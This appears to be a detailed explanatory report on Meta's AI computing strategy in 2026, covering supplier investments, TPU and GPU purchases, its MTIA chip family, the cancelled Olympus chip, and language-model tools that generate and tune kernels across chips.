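Nvidia is investing $3 billion in Meta and AMD $1 billion. Broadcom, Meta's partner in designing MTIA, is also investing. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported that at first the three had only "expressed interest". Nvidia and AMD then announced their amounts. Deutscher calculated Broadcom's investment as $1 billion by subtracting those amounts from the $5 billion Meta expected from all three.

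#### Are the suppliers paying for their own sales?

Nvidia and AMD are putting money into Meta, which will spend much of it on their chips. Critics worry that such arrangements make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier is partly paying for its own sales. 24/7 Wall St. notes that Nvidia now has a financial interest in Meta's success, while Meta depends on Nvidia's hardware. A fall in AI spending would therefore reduce both Nvidia's orders and the value of its Meta shares. TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026) describes the stock sale as coming amid growing fears of an AI bubble.

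The main reply is that the sums are small. Meta spends $5 billion in about two weeks at its third-quarter rate of capital spending. AMD's $1 billion is at most a tenth of the price of one gigawatt of its equipment, if Su's "double-digit billions" is accurate. At $625 a share, $5 billion of stock would give the three chipmakers about 0.3% of Meta between them, based on the roughly 2.6 billion shares implied by Meta's quarterly profit and earnings per share.

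Meta also did not need these suppliers to buy its shares. Investors asked for about five times as much common stock as Meta was selling, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 杨's *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*. The preferred stock was also in heavy demand. The share purchases are therefore poor evidence that Meta's orders depend on its suppliers' money. AMD's warrant is stronger evidence, because it could be worth tens of billions of dollars and rewards Meta directly for buying more GPUs.

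#### Whether Meta completed the sale

Meta completed only part of the plan in October. The common and preferred stock went on sale on 26 October, and Meta (2026) announced their pricing in a notice dated the same day. The $60 billion of gradual sales had not yet begun.

Even the $25 billion of common stock did not bring Meta cash immediately, because Meta sold it through forward sale agreements. Subsidiaries of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arranged to supply the banks handling the offering with 40 million shares, which they could borrow from existing holders, and investors bought them at $625 each. Meta will receive the money when it settles the agreements, normally by issuing new shares. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports that settlement is due by 19 November 2027 and should bring in about $24.9 billion before expenses. If the chipmakers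 bought common stock in this offering, their money may therefore reach Meta a year or more after their announcements. Meta's notice also does not confirm that the chipmakers received their shares, because an offering is priced before shares and money change hands.

The preferred stock can provide cash sooner. Meta offered it as 250 million depositary shares of $50 each, with each representing a twentieth of a preferred share. Press reports describe the whole fund-raising as a way to pay for AI infrastructure, but in its launch notice Meta gives a broader use for the net proceeds of this part, "general corporate purposes".

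### Google's TPUs in Meta's data centres

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It first built them for its own data centres, as Meta did with MTIA chips. Google has long rented TPUs to other companies through its cloud service, and it now also sells them for use outside its own data centres.

Meta is among the first outside users of Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported on 22 October, citing Google's developer blog, that the chips were already doing inference in production at Meta. They use a new version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that works directly with PyTorch, the AI framework Meta created. Earlier versions relied on Google's own framework, JAX.

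By October, Meta was further along with TPUs than with Helios racks. But production use could mean anything from a small service to a large share of Meta's inference, and nobody outside the companies can tell which without a quantity or a contract value. Working software also makes a larger purchase easier, whether or not Meta has agreed to one.

### Meta's spending and its 14-gigawatt goal

Meta's goal for 2027 is 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to press reports, but Meta has not confirmed this. The July report that Meta wanted to roughly double its capacity came from anonymous sources, as Stanciuc notes, and Meta declined to comment on the specifics. Meta is now building four computing clusters of more than 1 gigawatt each, according to 孙, and plans to nearly double its total capacity during 2026.

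To compare these figures with the chip orders, suppose that each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. One gigawatt then supports about 500,000 accelerators, or nearly 7,000 racks of 72.

| | Announced or reported size | Gigawatts | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, first stage | 1 gigawatt | 1 | 500,000 |
| AMD, maximum | Up to 6 gigawatts | 6 | 3 million |
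| Nvidia, February | "Millions" of GPUs | At least 4 | At least 2 million |
| Nvidia, October | No quantity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google TPUs | No quantity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's four large clusters | Over 1 gigawatt each | Over 4 | Over 2 million |
| Meta's reported goal for 2027 | 14 gigawatts | 14 | 7 million |

The February orders come to at least 10 gigawatts on this scale, but much of that equipment will arrive too late to count toward the 14-gigawatt goal. At the steady pace that the warrant's expiry date suggests, AMD would deliver only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Nvidia's schedule isn't public. The goal would also include Meta's MTIA chips and the equipment it had before 2026. Meta will install many of the chips it has ordered in the clusters, so the clusters' capacity doesn't add to the orders.

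These estimates depend heavily on the assumed 2 kilowatts per accelerator. At 3 kilowatts, the AMD order would shrink from 3 million GPUs to 2 million because its total power is fixed, while the Nvidia order, which is set as a number of GPUs, would need at least 6 gigawatts instead of 4. Companies may also count gigawatts differently. AMD's figure describes GPU deployments, while a company-wide goal may include ordinary servers, storage and cooling. Gigawatts also don't measure useful work, and the gain from newer chips may be much smaller for a recommendation model than for a language model.

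Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 54% of the quarter's revenue, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in all of 2026, after raising the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion. Analysts had expected about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure.

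These amounts make a goal of 14 gigawatts look ambitious but possible. If the goal means doubling from about 7 gigawatts, Meta has to add another 7. A $100 billion AMD deal implies a price of $17 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment would cost nearly $120 billion, or most of a year's capital spending at the 2026 rate. Meta also has to pay for land, buildings and power connections from the same budget.

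Meta's business no longer generates enough cash to cover its capital spending. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating income also fell, to $13.0 billion on revenue of $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026), but much of that fall came from a $10 billion legal settlement over young people's safety. Because Meta's chip orders run for years and its spending is still rising, even a modest saving on each accelerator would be worth billions of dollars.

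## Which work runs on Meta's chips and which on bought GPUs

Meta's AI work falls into four kinds: ranking and recommendation (R&R) inference, R&R training, generative inference, and the training of large language models. Coburn and colleagues used this division to explain why they optimised the MTIA 200 for R&R inference, which was then most of Meta's inference work. By late 2026 Meta's own chips also do R&R training, and Meta plans to start using them for generative inference during 2027. Meta trains its large language models on hardware it buys.

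| Work | What it mainly needs | Hardware in 2026 | Plans for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&R inference | Room for lookup tables, quick answers | MTIA 200, Nvidia and AMD GPUs | The same mix, reportedly with a custom AMD GPU |
| R&R training | Memory, fast links between chips | MTIA 300, Nvidia and AMD GPUs | The same mix, reportedly with a custom AMD GPU |
| Generative inference | Memory bandwidth | Mostly bought accelerators | MTIA 400, 450 and 500 alongside bought accelerators |
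| Training language models | 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, thousands of chips in step | Bought GPUs | Bought GPUs |

### R&R inference and the Andromeda retrieval engine

Meta cannot afford to run its best model on every advertisement each time someone opens Instagram, so it narrows the choice in stages. A retrieval model discards most of the candidates, an early-stage model ranks the thousands that remain, and a late-stage model ranks about the last hundred. Coburn and colleagues list typical numbers of candidates and the arithmetic each one needs. Multiplying them gives the total for each stage:

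| Stage | Candidates | Operations per candidate | Operations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 1–10 million | 1–10 trillion |
| Early ranking | 10,000 | 10–100 million | 0.1–1 trillion |
| Late ranking | 100 | 0.2–2 billion | 20–200 billion |

Retrieval uses the simplest models but needs the most arithmetic overall, at least if the model scores every candidate. All three stages have to finish while the person waits. Meta requires one of its five most important recommendation models to finish 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds.

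Small chips suit this work because the models vary widely in size. Some need only a few gigabytes of memory and would leave most of a large GPU idle. Meta puts 24 MTIA 200s in a server, which do about as much R&R work as its server with eight GPUs. Meta wrote in March that its hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips run R&R models for both ordinary posts and ads.

Meta uses GPUs for the models that the MTIA 200 isn't suited to. Coburn and colleagues chose not to design the chip to cover every model at Meta, because that would have made it worse at its main job. As models grow more complex, the MTIA 200 becomes unable to return results in time at a reasonable cost sooner than a GPU of the same period does.

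Andromeda, the retrieval engine of Meta's advertising system, runs on both Meta's own chips and bought GPUs. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand. When Meta introduced Andromeda in December 2024, it ran on MTIA chips and Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU with a GPU. Meta reported that the retrieval model's capacity increased 10,000-fold. Recall, the share of worthwhile advertisements that survive this stage, rose by 6%, and advertisement quality rose by 8% in selected segments.

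In January 2026 Meta told investors that it had extended Andromeda to AMD GPUs and that Andromeda's computing efficiency had nearly tripled. Changes to the model contributed to that gain, so the figure doesn't measure how well any one maker's chips perform. Meta also hasn't published how it divides Andromeda's work among the three makers' chips. Still, this is the best documented of the four kinds of work, with a named service and measurements from live use.

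### R&R training and the GEM model

Lookup tables can hold over 99% of an R&R model's parameters, according to Krishnamurthy and Bland. Meta trains some of these models on the MTIA 300, which it designed around exchanging table rows between chips. AMD reports that Meta also trains R&R models on AMD's MI350 GPUs.

Meta trains its most ambitious advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), on several thousand latest-generation GPUs, according to an engineering post from August (Meta, 2026). The GPUs sit in groups of eight connected by NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, so they must be Nvidia GPUs. The post does not mention MTIA. GEM has trillions of parameters in lookup tables and billions more in the layers that process what it looks up. Meta mainly uses it as a teacher, transferring what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that handle live traffic.

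GPUs are not well suited to GEM. The training job uses only 20–25% of their peak arithmetic speed, even after Meta doubled the job's efficiency over 12 months. One problem is that users' activity histories range from hundreds of entries to tens of thousands. Standard software pads the short histories with blanks, which can waste half the arithmetic, so Meta wrote its own version that skips them. Some data exchanges between GPUs also occupied about 24 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that do the arithmetic, which reduced efficiency by up to 15%.

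The MTIA 300 avoids this conflict by using separate message engines, but Meta also found a partial fix for GPUs. It moved one common type of exchange to the GPU's existing copying hardware, which freed 23 of the 24 blocks and made training about 5% faster. The MTIA 300's advantage in communication therefore depends partly on how well Meta has tuned the GPU software.

Meta hasn't explained why it trains GEM on GPUs instead of the MTIA 300, but arithmetic speed is a likely reason. One routine Meta wrote for GEM's attention layers reaches 1,145 teraFLOPS on a single GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly twice the MTIA 300's peak rating of about 600. Like a language model, GEM requires a lot of arithmetic, and the total used in its training quadrupled in 12 months. Scale may also matter, since the production model in Meta's published MTIA 300 test ran on 40 accelerators, compared with several thousand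 for GEM.

One advertisement on Instagram can depend on chips from several makers. Meta trains GEM on Nvidia GPUs and uses it to train smaller models. Andromeda selects candidate ads on Nvidia, AMD or MTIA hardware, and the smaller models score them. Rijo notes that Meta has not disclosed which chips run each of the smaller models.

### Generative inference

Meta plans to use the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 mainly for generative inference into 2027, work that needs memory bandwidth above all. Meta has described using MTIA chips in production for ranking and recommendation models, but for generative models it has described only tests and plans.

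The MTIA 400 may be the first to change this. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* relays a Reuters report that Meta hoped to install the fourth version of its chip by September, which would be the MTIA 400, counting from the MTIA 100. *Meta’s chip move is real, not theater* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, also cites Reuters and gives the chip's code name as Iris. Arke should follow in the first half of 2027. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) calls Arke a training chip, but Meta designed it primarily for inference.

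For now, bought accelerators appear to do most of Meta's generative inference. Google's TPUs already do some of it, and NVIDIA is working with Meta to make the models behind Muse cheaper to run. Meta also expects to keep buying GPUs for inference. The Decoder's *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta* says the AMD agreement focuses on inference, and TechRadar quotes Zuckerberg as saying it is for "efficient inference compute". Meta therefore uses GPUs for inference as well as training. It has too little capacity to launch Muse worldwide, so it can use both GPUs and MTIA chips.

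### Why Meta trains language models on bought hardware

Meta argues in its technical post that chipmakers design mainstream GPUs for large-scale pre-training and that customers then use them, often less economically, for inference. If so, a custom chip offers the least advantage over GPUs in pre-training.

It is also a risky place to introduce a new chip. Thousands of accelerators have to complete each step of training before any can start the next. Meta's post on GEM gives the time for one step, which applies equally to language models:

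Step time = the longest time any accelerator takes, where each takes the longer of its computing time and its communication time

In training, a single slow chip, or a software fault that affects only a few chips, delays the entire job. If 9,999 chips finish in 1 second and one takes 1.2 seconds, the other 9,999 have to wait for it. In inference, a faulty server affects only the requests it receives, and software can send those to other servers.

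The MTIA 450 also does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Meta gives a ratio of four for the latest GPUs. The extra 4-bit speed is useful for running a finished model. Training with so few bits is harder because small errors can build up, and Meta calls doing so without losing quality an industry-wide challenge. Even in GEM, Meta keeps some sensitive layers at 16 bits.

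Sherwood News points out that inference is also more predictable than training. Once Meta knows which models it will run, its engineers can add circuits for the operations those models use most. Researchers developing the next model keep changing how they train it, so they benefit more from a GPU's flexibility and mature software.

In March, Song told CNBC that Meta would not use the new chips to train large language models. But the technical post Song signed says the MTIA 450 and 500 can support generative training "as needed", and that the four chips together "lay the groundwork for future GenAI training". It gives no date for such training. Song's comment and the post are compatible if the comment was about Meta's plans and the post was about what the chips can do. A week earlier, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, had also spoken of plans to build processors that can train future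 models, Bloomberg reported.

Some training work might move to MTIA chips sooner. In much of post-training, the stage after pre-training, the model generates answers and software adjusts its parameters based on how good the answers are. MTIA chips could generate the answers, which is inference, while GPUs compute the adjustments. TBPN Digest's *Meta expands AI chip roadmap with new ARC project on TSMC 2nm* (2025) reported that Meta was planning a chip called ARC for post-training and inference, with mass production in the first half of 2027. The name and date suggest that ARC was Arke, which Meta has since presented mainly as an inference chip.

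### The cancelled Olympus chip

Meta tried to develop its own chip for training generative models. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Meta's leaders wanted to train AI systems on in-house chips by 2026, starting with recommendation models and then moving to generative products. The MTIA 300 met the goal for recommendation models. For generative AI, Meta was working on Olympus, a chip that would both train and run models.

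Olympus was more ambitious than the rest of the family. Wccftech, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, linked it to TSMC's 2-nanometre process and reported that Arke was a later addition to Meta's plans. According to TBPN Digest, Meta postponed Olympus in July 2025, from late 2027 to the first half of 2028, so it could redesign the chip to compete directly with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

The chip would also have worked more like a GPU. Existing MTIA chips use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction operates on a whole row of numbers. Olympus was to use SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), as Nvidia's GPUs do. With SIMT, the programmer writes instructions for one small task, or thread, and the hardware runs many copies at once, even when some take a different path through the code. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, SIMT suits training software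 better but is harder to build.

The SIMT design came from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta bought in 2025. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the purchase price at more than $2.5 billion. They report that Meta cancelled Olympus because the chip's packaging and surrounding system were too ambitious and its software was far from ready. KOCPC's source also mentions a long development cycle and difficulty controlling power consumption.

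The Information reported the cancellation in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s chip shot*. Dataconomy adds that Meta was turning to a simpler training chip. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, then assured investors that the MTIA programme was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was already shipping chips for it.

Song confirmed the cancellation in September and said cost was one of the main reasons. By then, Meta had expected Olympus in 2028 or 2029. 杨 reports Song's argument that costs become crucial once a company is building several gigawatts of capacity. At that scale, Song said, it is completely unacceptable if a chip for both training and inference costs about 30% more than one for inference alone.

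This explanation fits the earlier reports, since a complex, late and power-hungry chip will usually be expensive too. But Song runs the chip programme and has reason to present the cancellation as a financial choice instead of an engineering failure. Meta hasn't abandoned the idea. Ma and colleagues report that a new project called Phoebe will use Rivos technology, with a design due to go to the manufacturer in 2028, though some employees believe Meta could eventually cancel that too. Meanwhile, Meta is keeping its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600.

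### Testing the 30% argument

At a 30% higher price, the money for 100 inference chips buys only 77 dual-purpose chips. Each of those 77 has to do 30% more useful work for Meta to break even. If both types run models equally fast, the extra work has to come from using the dual-purpose chips during hours when inference chips would sit idle. How much idle time there is then decides the matter:

| Time that inference chips are busy | Time that dual-purpose chips must be busy to break even |
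|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 77% | 100% |
| 85% | Impossible (over 100%) |

Some of Meta's accelerators probably sit idle at times. Coburn and colleagues write that the company has to keep substantial spare capacity for peaks in demand, which often leaves accelerators underused. In principle, a shared pool of chips could run models for users at busy times and train new ones when traffic falls.

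Pre-training fits poorly into those gaps because it needs thousands of chips for weeks and cannot stop whenever more people open their apps. Shorter jobs, such as retraining R&R models, fit better, but the MTIA 450 and 500 can already do them without the 30% premium. This strengthens Song's argument, because the premium would add only the ability to do heavier training, which is the hardest to schedule around users.

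The calculation is too strict in one respect, because it counts an hour of training as worth no more than an hour of inference. If the training would otherwise run on a GPU that costs twice as much for the same work, every hour moved to the shared pool saves twice as much. With inference chips busy 60% of the time, the pool would then break even at 69% instead of 78%. Meta could also use dual-purpose chips for training while they are new and for inference once better training hardware arrives.

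Song's argument is therefore strongest if Meta can keep its inference chips busy most of the time, which demand for Muse may help it do. The 30% figure is hard to check because Song offered it as a hypothetical and Meta has published no costs to support it. The argument also only applies to combining training and inference in one chip, so it doesn't explain why Meta buys training GPUs instead of designing a separate training chip. The difficulties with Olympus and the risk of delaying a new language model to save money on hardware explain that better.

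### The reduced-memory AMD GPU

AMD's custom GPU for Meta may be a more specialised chip than its name suggests. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, relays a SemiAnalysis report that it has 144 gigabytes of memory, against 432 in the standard version. According to Ma and colleagues, the custom version has half as much computing silicon and half as many stacks of HBM, each with 8 layers of memory instead of 12. Half as many stacks with two-thirds as many layers each give one-third of the memory, which agrees with Shilov's figures.

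Ma and colleagues report that Meta's recommendation teams chose a design with a smaller GPU beside each CPU, which gives a rack more CPU power relative to its GPU power. Recommendation models need CPUs to prepare their data and can keep their lookup tables in the CPUs' cheaper memory.

The same change would hurt a language model. If a rack still holds 72 of the GPUs, its HBM falls from about 31 terabytes to 10, half of what a rack of MTIA 400s has. Meta settled on the design before it formed TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. According to Ma and colleagues, that group has no interest in the reduced version and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

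Meta has ordered hardware to suit its recommendation models before. Most buyers of Nvidia's GB200 system got two GPUs for each CPU, but Meta ordered a version called Ariel with one. Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard system's. They believe that Meta's entire GB200 fleet was Ariel, so its language model teams had to work with CPUs and memory they did not need. For the next generation, Meta went back to the standard version. Ariel shows the risk of using one hardware design for all of Meta's teams, and in that sense it supports Song's case against a dual-purpose chip.

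Only SemiAnalysis has reported the details of the AMD chip. AMD has confirmed that it is making a custom GPU for Meta, and TechRadar reports that the design should support both training and inference at large scale. Ma and colleagues urged the two companies to switch to the full version, so they evidently thought the decision could still change.

If their report is right, Meta will partly reverse the usual division in 2027, in which custom chips handle recommendations and GPUs handle generative AI. Its own MTIA 450, with 288 gigabytes of HBM, will run language models, while a custom GPU bought from AMD, with half as much HBM, will handle recommendations. The shift could be large, because AMD plans to use that GPU for the whole first gigawatt of its agreement with Meta.

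### MTIA's unknown share of Meta's computing

Meta publishes no figure for MTIA's share of its computing. Song's September interview gives the best indication of scale. By then, Meta had committed to deploying more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months, 杨 reports, and Song expected the pace to increase after that unless the AI market collapsed.

One gigawatt is about 7% of Meta's reported goal of 14 gigawatts for 2027, or about a seventh of the 7 gigawatts it may need to add to reach that goal. These estimates are rough because the commitment is for more than 1 gigawatt, its 12-month period doesn't match the goal's, and Meta was already using MTIA chips.

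The chips Meta had deployed by March look less important when measured by power than by number. An MTIA 200 has a limit of 85 watts, so even 900,000 of them would draw less than 80 megawatts. But by Meta's comparison of its servers, three MTIA 200s do about as much ranking and recommendation work as one of the GPUs it was using then, so 900,000 would replace about 300,000 GPUs.

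## Running the same models on different makers' chips

Buying chips from several makers helps Meta only if it can move its models from one maker's chips to another's. If the language model behind Muse ran only on Nvidia GPUs, a jump in demand could leave Meta short of GPUs while MTIA chips sat idle in the same data centre.

Kernels are the main thing tying a model to a chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of a model, such as multiplying two matrices, on one kind of chip. Chipmakers supply ready-made kernels for common operations, and a compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a chip can execute, can generate many of the others. Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (April 2026) explains that engineers cannot simply recompile an Nvidia kernel for AMD GPUs or MTIA, because the chips differ in their memory, their instructions and the way they divide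 up work.

Meta needs many kernels. Its advertising system often has more than 1,500 models, which use over 200 operations to prepare data, such as replacing a page's ID with its row number in a lookup table, in addition to the usual matrix arithmetic. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the blog post, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one platform. At that rate, one person would need between 23 and 92 years to cover 200 operations on three makers' chips, and would have to redo part of the work for each new generation of hardware.

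### From PyTorch to an MTIA chip

Meta's engineers write their models in PyTorch. One part of a recommendation model called InterFormer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, applies an activation function and rescales the output. This takes a few lines of PyTorch, none of which refer to a particular chip.

PyTorch can run those lines in two ways. In eager mode, it launches a kernel for each operation as it reaches that operation. In graph mode, it first records the operations and the connections between them as a graph, which engineers can capture with torch.compile when the program runs or with torch.export in advance. Many complex models do not fit entirely into graph mode. Partly for that reason, Coburn and colleagues added hardware to the MTIA 200 that launches eager-mode kernels in under a microsecond.

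The graph compiler then fuses operations into a single kernel where it can. Fusing reduces memory traffic because the chip does not have to store an intermediate result and read it back. For the InterFormer example, PyTorch's standard compiler produces one kernel for the multiplication and another for everything else, and the data passes through memory three times. Meta built MTIA's graph compiler on TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler. Compiling can also be slow, and in an example from PyTorch it took 30 minutes, about two-thirds of that in TorchInductor.

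The compiler generates many of its kernels in Triton, a language in which a programmer specifies operations on blocks of numbers and leaves much of the detail to software. A GPU assigns each block to a group of threads, while MTIA assigns it to a processing element. Other compilers then translate the Triton code into instructions for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs or MTIA's RISC-V cores. Most of the steps from PyTorch to the chip can therefore be the same for all three makers, though each maker's chips need their own final stages.

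While the model runs, a program called the runtime reserves memory on the chip, schedules the kernels and coordinates the chips that share the work. The same graph contains both the arithmetic and the data exchanges between chips, so the runtime can schedule them together.

For language models, Meta adds vLLM, an open-source program that manages users' requests. A plugin replaces vLLM's versions of important operations with MTIA kernels, including one for FlashAttention, a method of computing attention with less memory traffic. The rest of vLLM works as it does on a GPU, including continuous batching, which lets a new request join a batch as soon as another finishes.

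### TritorX writes kernels that give the right answer

PyTorch's core library, ATen, contains hundreds of basic operations, called operators. A new chip needs kernels for all the operators its models use. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system at Meta that uses language models to write these kernels for MTIA.

TritorX gives the language model PyTorch's description of an operator and three example kernels, and the model writes a candidate kernel. A linter, which is a program that checks code, rejects candidates that break MTIA's rules or call an existing PyTorch operator instead of doing the calculation. TritorX then runs the candidate on an MTIA chip and compares its output with a CPU's. If the code fails to compile, crashes or gives a wrong answer, the model gets the error report and tries again, up to 15 times in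 each of three attempts.

This produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%. Hammond and colleagues counted an operator only if its kernel passed all of PyTorch's tests for it, which cover different number formats, input sizes and options. There are more than 20,000 tests in total. With 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours.

The 84.7% figure combines the successes of many runs. In a single run, the better of the two main language models covered 72%. The 568 operators also exclude 61 that MTIA does not support or that were impractical to test, such as those using complex or random numbers. Counting those 61 as failures would lower coverage to about 76%.

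Even high coverage may not be enough to run a model. Hammond and colleagues tested TritorX on a small public language model, a public recommendation model and two of Meta's own models. It supplied between 80% and 87% of the operators each one needed, and engineers would have to provide the rest in some other way. In later conference slides, they write that the generated operators worked "out of the box" for four production models, but also that generated kernels are "only as good as their tests". In the paper, however, only 80–84% of the kernels that had passed PyTorch's tests also passed with the four models' real inputs, though further work by TritorX raised this to 87–100%.

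Meta can also run TritorX before a chip exists. On a simulator of a future MTIA generation, one run covered 73.1% of the operators, and Meta's compiler and chip engineers received a list of the failures. However, TritorX does not optimize kernels for speed.

### KernelEvolve searches for faster kernels

KernelEvolve treats speed as a search problem. A language model writes several versions of a kernel, and the system tests each one on the intended chip. It gives each version a score:

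Score = time PyTorch's version takes ÷ time the new kernel takes

A kernel that takes half as long as PyTorch's scores 2, and one that gives a wrong answer scores 0. The system measures what is slowing down the most promising kernels, gives the language model those measurements and prompts it to write new versions. One search took 300 steps.

The two systems give the language model very different information about the hardware. TritorX worked best with simple prompts and no MTIA manuals. KernelEvolve retrieves pages from a library of more than 100 documents on MTIA, Nvidia and AMD chips. Liao and colleagues report that without the MTIA pages, language models write GPU-style code that fails. The systems probably differ because TritorX aims for working code, while KernelEvolve also aims for speed. A model can use error messages to get its code working, but it cannot learn from them that a specialised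 unit would have made the code faster.

| | TritorX | KernelEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Correct kernels for as many operators as possible | Fast kernels for Meta's production models |
| Chips | MTIA, including a simulated future chip | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, MTIA |
| Operators covered | 481 of 568 | 160 of 160 on each of three chips |
| Test of correctness | All of PyTorch's tests for the operator | Output close to PyTorch's on sample inputs |
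| Speed-up over PyTorch | Not a goal | 1.25–17 times on selected production kernels |

The three chips in the 160-operator test were Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and "MTIA v3", presumably the MTIA 300. All 480 kernels were correct, but Liao and colleagues chose the operators themselves and describe them as relatively simple. Of six operators shown in detail, four were faster than PyTorch's versions, while addition ran at 0.7 times PyTorch's speed. KernelEvolve also solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks from Stanford.

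The gains were larger on the operations Meta uses in its own services. For the InterFormer example, KernelEvolve wrote a single kernel that loads the data once, does every step and writes the result once. The kernel ran 1.2–1.4 times as fast as PyTorch's version on large batches and up to 2.6 times as fast on small ones. The 17-fold gain was on MTIA, for an operation used to train models.

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a model. If an operation takes 10% of the running time and becomes 17 times as fast, the whole model runs only about 10% faster. Meta reports two results for whole models, which are more useful for judging the savings. Andromeda runs on three makers' chips, and KernelEvolve raised its inference throughput on Nvidia GPUs by over 60%. On MTIA, KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of an advertising model by over 25%.

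### Whether models need rewriting for MTIA

In its March technical post, Meta writes of graph mode, "No MTIA-specific rewrites are required to enable models," and says it can therefore run production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time. This claim is believable for the PyTorch code of a model whose operators all have MTIA kernels. Someone still has to supply those kernels, and Meta's papers describe cases where they were missing.

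A missing kernel for even a minor operation can keep an entire model from running solely on MTIA. For example, the operation that replaces IDs with row numbers used five PyTorch operators that the MTIA 200 did not support and three that MTIA v3 did not. Liao and colleagues write that without a kernel, Meta must either rewrite the model or run that part on a CPU, and that neither is acceptable for its live services. The CPUs inside the accelerator servers have too little spare capacity, so the work would go to separate servers. In one production system, this added 10–20 milliseconds of network delay to each request, which had to be answered in less than 100 milliseconds.

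KernelEvolve filled this gap with one kernel that does the whole replacement on the chip. On the MTIA 200, the kernel was about four times as fast as PyTorch's version for the largest batch but slower for small batches. On MTIA v3, where PyTorch's version had improved, the kernel ran the largest batch at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed. Meta's software therefore checks the input size and uses PyTorch's version where that is faster.

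The same thing can happen on GPUs. KernelEvolve tuned an H100 kernel for the input sizes in Meta's advertising models, and on a much larger input the kernel ran at about half the speed of the best standard version. A model can therefore lose much of its speed when it is moved to another chip or its input sizes change, even if its answers are still correct.

Making a model fast on MTIA may also involve changing the model. Coburn and colleagues list designing models and chips together among the factors that decide whether a custom chip succeeds. They also found that the first matrix kernels for the MTIA 200 were inefficient, especially on small matrices, because the kernels did not use the chip's more powerful instructions. Triton now has optional extensions for MTIA that let programmers choose, for example, how to divide work between the two cores of a processing element or when to pass data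 directly to a neighbouring element. Kernels that use these extensions need changes before they can run on a GPU.

Code for MTIA still needs debugging, even with automated tools. MTIA can read and write memory only at addresses that are multiples of 32 bytes, so Triton code that works on a GPU may crash on MTIA. Meta's debugger can pause and step through individual processing elements, and KernelEvolve can inspect and correct the generated C++ code without repeating the whole compilation. People still have to write the tests and hardware documents and deal with compiler faults.

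They also have to decide how close two answers must be. Meta's blog post calls KernelEvolve's accuracy check "bitwise", which would mean the results must be identical, but the paper describes a comparison within a small tolerance. A tolerance makes more sense, because different kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A ranking model moved from a GPU to MTIA may therefore score an advertisement slightly differently, and Meta has to make sure such differences do not affect the quality of its results.

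Most of this evidence comes from recommendation models. In *Meta's MTIA Roadmap*, StorageReview expects the MTIA 450 and 500 to provide the first large-scale test of whether Meta's chips and standardised software can compete with mainstream GPUs for generative AI.

### The lead of CUDA and ROCm

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, dates from 2007, and AMD's equivalent, ROCm, from 2016. Each includes libraries of tuned kernels and a way to program the maker's GPUs. Programmers outside the two companies have also published a lot of code and advice for GPUs, which language models are trained on. MTIA is used only inside Meta, so public language models have been trained on almost no code for it.

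Liao and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the libraries. They used KernelEvolve to write kernels for a one-dimensional convolution, an operation that summarises a person's click history by sliding a window along it. They compared these kernels with PyTorch's direct version and with a common workaround that treats the history as a two-dimensional image so that PyTorch can use better-tuned library code.

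| Chip | Speed-up over the direct version | Speed-up over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

A large speed-up means the existing software was making poor use of the chip. This was the case for MTIA on this operation, where a generated kernel ran almost five times as fast as the better of the two standard versions. The table does not show which chip is fastest, because each result is relative to that chip's own baseline.

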